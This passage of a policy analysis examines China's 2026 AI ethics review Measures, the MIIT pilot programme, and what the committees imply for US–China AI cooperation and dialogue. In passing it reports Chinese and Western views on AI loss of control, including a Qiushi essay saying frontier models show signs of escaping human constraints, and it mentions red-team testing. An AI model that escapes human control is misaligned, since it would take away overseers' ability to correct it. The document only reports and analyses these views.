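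Concordia AI had said that the effect of the 2026 Measures would depend on further implementation details. MIIT provided some of them on 9 May 2026, when it announced its pilot programme. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* gives the most useful account in English. Provinces had until 20 May to nominate one or two cities each, and the pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November. The cities were to set up committees and service centres, carry out reviews, try out certifying ethics management systems and help turn their experience into standards. The programme as a whole was to produce more than five standards and a database of ethics risk cases.

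Provincial authorities also had to conduct at least three expert re-examinations during the six months. This is a low target for provinces that MIIT chose because of their AI industries. Officials may have wanted to start slowly, or they may expect few projects to need a second review once Article 26 has excluded public chatbots.

MIIT planned to check progress every month and reward successful regions with publicity, favourable policies and funding. Such rewards can get a new system running quickly, but they can also encourage cities to aim for what is easy to count, such as committees, reviews and standards. A city that persuaded a company to drop a dangerous project might have less to report.

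On 26 August MIIT said it was organising AI ethics reviews in several cities, but Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), which reported the statement, gave no figures for them. Web and news searches found no results from the pilot and no AI service centre that had opened. The lack of results means little so far, because the pilot only ended on 30 November and the cities still had to submit their final reports.

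The officials and news outlets cited here also give no total for registered committees and report no refused projects or penalties. Refusals or penalties may still have occurred, since a committee can refuse a project without announcing it publicly. Article 30 of the 2026 Measures, which covers registration and annual reports, does not mention publication.

Some Chinese specialists have also raised concerns. At the founding of a national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said that the field had consensus but lacked action. In Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), Jiang explained that ethical principles were hard to put into practice because they had no concrete measures attached. This criticism fits the six criteria fairly well. For instance, a committee has to decide whether a model is robust in "extreme situations",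 but the Measures do not define an extreme situation or set a pass mark.

Medicine has the longest experience of ethics review, but it has not solved the problem of quality either. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, said in China Science Daily's *AI与伦理* (2026) that ethics committees varied widely in ability between institutions, and that researchers must follow the approved plan in substance, not just in form. Liu also warned that accepting another institution's review should not mean having no review. The same risk exists in AI, because Article 18 of the 2026 Measures allows organisations working on a joint project to recognise each other's reviews.

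Software may help inexperienced committees. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that researchers in philosophy and AI presented a new version of an AI agent for ethics review in July 2026. A tool like this could point out risks that committee members had missed, but it could also make it easier to produce reviews that nobody reads.

Paperwork can become more important over time, as the algorithm registry did. According to Sheehan, some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. At the first meetings about these filings, CAC officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details". Sheehan still expected the registry to be useful, because officials were learning from it and could reuse it in later rules. The CAC did reuse it, first in its rules on deep synthesis and then in those on generative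 AI. Ethics committees could also become more important, but the registry had the advantage of a powerful regulator that dealt with companies directly.

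## What the readings imply for international cooperation

China has linked ethics review to its diplomacy since October 2023, when it launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of how it thinks countries should govern AI. The Initiative calls on countries to build ethics review systems. MIIT presented the 2025 draft of the AI rules as a way to carry out the Initiative, and Articles 4 and 5 of the final 2026 Measures promote international standards and exchange. Clauses like these are common in Chinese technology rules. They show that Beijing welcomes foreign cooperation in principle, but they don't commit anyone to a particular project.

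The Party's 2022 policy on science ethics requires joint research with foreign partners to pass ethics review in each partner's country, so a Chinese laboratory cannot rely on a foreign university's approval alone.

Western analysts have offered plenty of advice on cooperating with China over AI, but those cited here base it on Chinese AI policy as a whole, not on the ethics review rules. Applying it to ethics committees requires an inference that these analysts have not made.

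### If the committees are a safety tool

If ethics committees become an important tool for AI safety, as Concordia AI hopes, foreign safety bodies would want to know what the committees ask. The easiest way to cooperate would be to compare review criteria, since neither side would have to reveal secrets or trust the other. British or American specialists could suggest, for instance, extending the controllability criterion from users to developers.

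Sharing information about incidents would be harder. Graylin and colleagues describe a proposal from a session at the Shanghai conference for countries to agree on how to classify AI incidents, what format to report them in and what thresholds make them urgent. The precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Graylin values because the two sides expected to remain adversaries. China's ethics committees could supply some cases, since project leaders must tell them when a project's risks change. But the committees have no general duty to pass these reports to Beijing, so Chinese officials might have nothing to share.

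Graylin also favours shared tests and mutual recognition of the results. Ethics approvals are poorly suited to mutual recognition because a committee mostly judges a plan, whereas a test measures what a finished model can do. The 2022 policy also points towards two approvals for a joint project rather than mutual recognition.

Cooperation also faces a political obstacle. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and methods of evaluating models, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). But Cai warned that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into review frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The US government would presumably object to joining Chinese frameworks on the same terms.

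Matt Sheehan argued in 2023 that other countries could learn from the structure of China's AI regulations even if they rejected the content. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he applies this argument to the United States. He thinks it should not copy Chinese regulation, many parts of which conflict with American values on free speech and state power over companies, but that it could learn from China's system of registration, testing and technical standards. Chinese regulators first used this system to control information and later adapted it to AI companions and agents.

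Sheehan does not mention ethics committees, but they fit his argument well. A country could require independent review before a risky AI project starts but write entirely different criteria. It would also inherit the structure's weaknesses, such as a committee that the developer appoints and pays for.

### Two meanings of "safety"

If ethics review serves political control, the main danger is that negotiators will agree on words but mean different things by them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it can refer to protection from accidents or from enemies and disorder. Paul Triolo writes in the Asia Society report that in China *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control over AI or its use in cyberattacks and weapons.

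Suppose the two governments agreed that developers must carry out "safety testing" before releasing their most capable models. American officials might mean testing whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. The Chinese text would use the term *anquan* testing, which could refer to the tests on political questions that CAC already requires. China could then truthfully say it was complying without changing anything. Negotiators could avoid this by naming the specific tests in the agreement.

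The term "control" is also ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi also used a different term, "loss of control" (*shikong*), which Arcesati thinks probably means AI systems going wrong.

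The ethics rules are clearer than the speeches on this point. The controllability criterion in the 2026 Measures is mostly technical, so a foreign engineer could discuss it without first settling what the Party means by control. The criterion would be a much better starting point for cooperation than "public order."

The China Media Project's critique of CAC's content standards implies caution about any broad agreement on AI safety, because such an agreement could make censorship seem respectable. Graylin attributes a similar worry to the sceptics, who he thinks are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the status quo and gives each side something new to verify.

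Graylin's answer works for narrow, technical agreements, such as a shared test of whether AI models help with cyberattacks. It works less well for a joint declaration in which countries praise each other's ethics systems, because outsiders would have nothing to verify.

### If the committees are paperwork

If ethics committees approve everything, their approval is weak evidence that a model is safe. Foreign governments would then do better to discuss testing with China, which several analysts already recommend for other reasons.

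Scott Singer (2026), Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the US and China should start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. He compares this to crash-testing cars, except that AI models change after they go on sale. He suggests discussing how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he says neither side should explain the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge of fields like biology that could increase the risks.

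Sheehan makes a similar proposal and suggests a rule of thumb for what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

China has people who could take part in such talks. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests for extreme risks gave results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his own company's. But Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. Ethics committees do have authority, but they are not required to test for dangerous capabilities. If Chinese standards made such tests part of an ethics application, foreign advice on testing could improve the committees too.

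The reading of ethics review as paperwork also affects what Washington should accept in a bargain. Sheehan and Singer both reject "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would relax its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan argues that safety work done as a half-hearted concession to another country won't succeed. Ethics review would be an especially easy concession for China to make, because it already requires it.

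Asking about the ethics review could still be useful. Sheehan argues that dialogue can show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if nobody can take its promises on trust. American officials could ask their counterparts to describe how a committee reviewed one advanced model, with the company's name removed. An answer about quorums and deadlines would support the reading that the review is paperwork, and an answer about tests the committee had insisted on would count against it.

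### Whether Beijing will discuss loss of control

After visiting the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin predicted that proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI were unlikely to win China's support. He expected more from joint work against people who would use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. His contacts close to the regulators had told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

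There was already some evidence of Chinese concern about extreme risks from AI. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned in 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese roadmap for AI standards. A report for a forum organised by CAC described risks to "even human survival", as Concordia AI noted, but the report had some foreign contributors and was not a policy statement.

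Xi's speech carried more weight. Arcesati calls it his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, attributes the shift to the progress of Chinese models. According to Lu, when those models lagged behind, officials saw the dangers of the underlying models as distant and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu thinks Beijing has more reason to show that it shares international concerns, and sees an opening for talks with the United States. Triolo, in the same publication as Graylin, also thought Chinese ideas of safety were beginning to change.

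The evidence has continued to build since then. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI published a brief headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" (AIxBio means the use of AI in biology). In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

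Graylin's account of official thinking therefore looks out of date, or at least incomplete. His account of the companies may still be right, since an essay in a Party journal doesn't change how a laboratory spends its money. Arcesati also doubted in July that China's leaders were worried about misaligned AI, as Western researchers use the term. An essay in the Party's top theory journal the day before Xi's speech seemed to lean towards a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgement and power.

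The important question for ethics review is whether this concern reaches the people who run it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took Xi's speech as a sign that AI regulation and ethics had become a much higher priority, and expected more testing of models' capabilities before release. MIIT and MOST could respond by adding dangerous capabilities to the re-examination list, which would be better evidence of the concern than another speech because companies would have to comply.

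### Where US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer considers them a failure. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Concordia AI, however, credits the talks with leading to an agreement later that year on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

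Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which is close to the topics Graylin expected to succeed.

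China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed on a further round in November and a communication channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

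Bessent expected the dialogue to also cover methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 5 December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the November round had taken place or that the incident channel was working.

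Some American specialists expect little from AI talks with China. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with strict export controls. Former US diplomat Jay Kimmel is more willing to try, but recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

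None of the official statements above mentions ethics review. One reason may be that the talks run through a trade channel, and MIIT and MOST, which know the committees best, don't lead China's trade talks. The subjects chosen so far also concern existing models, whereas ethics review starts before development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.
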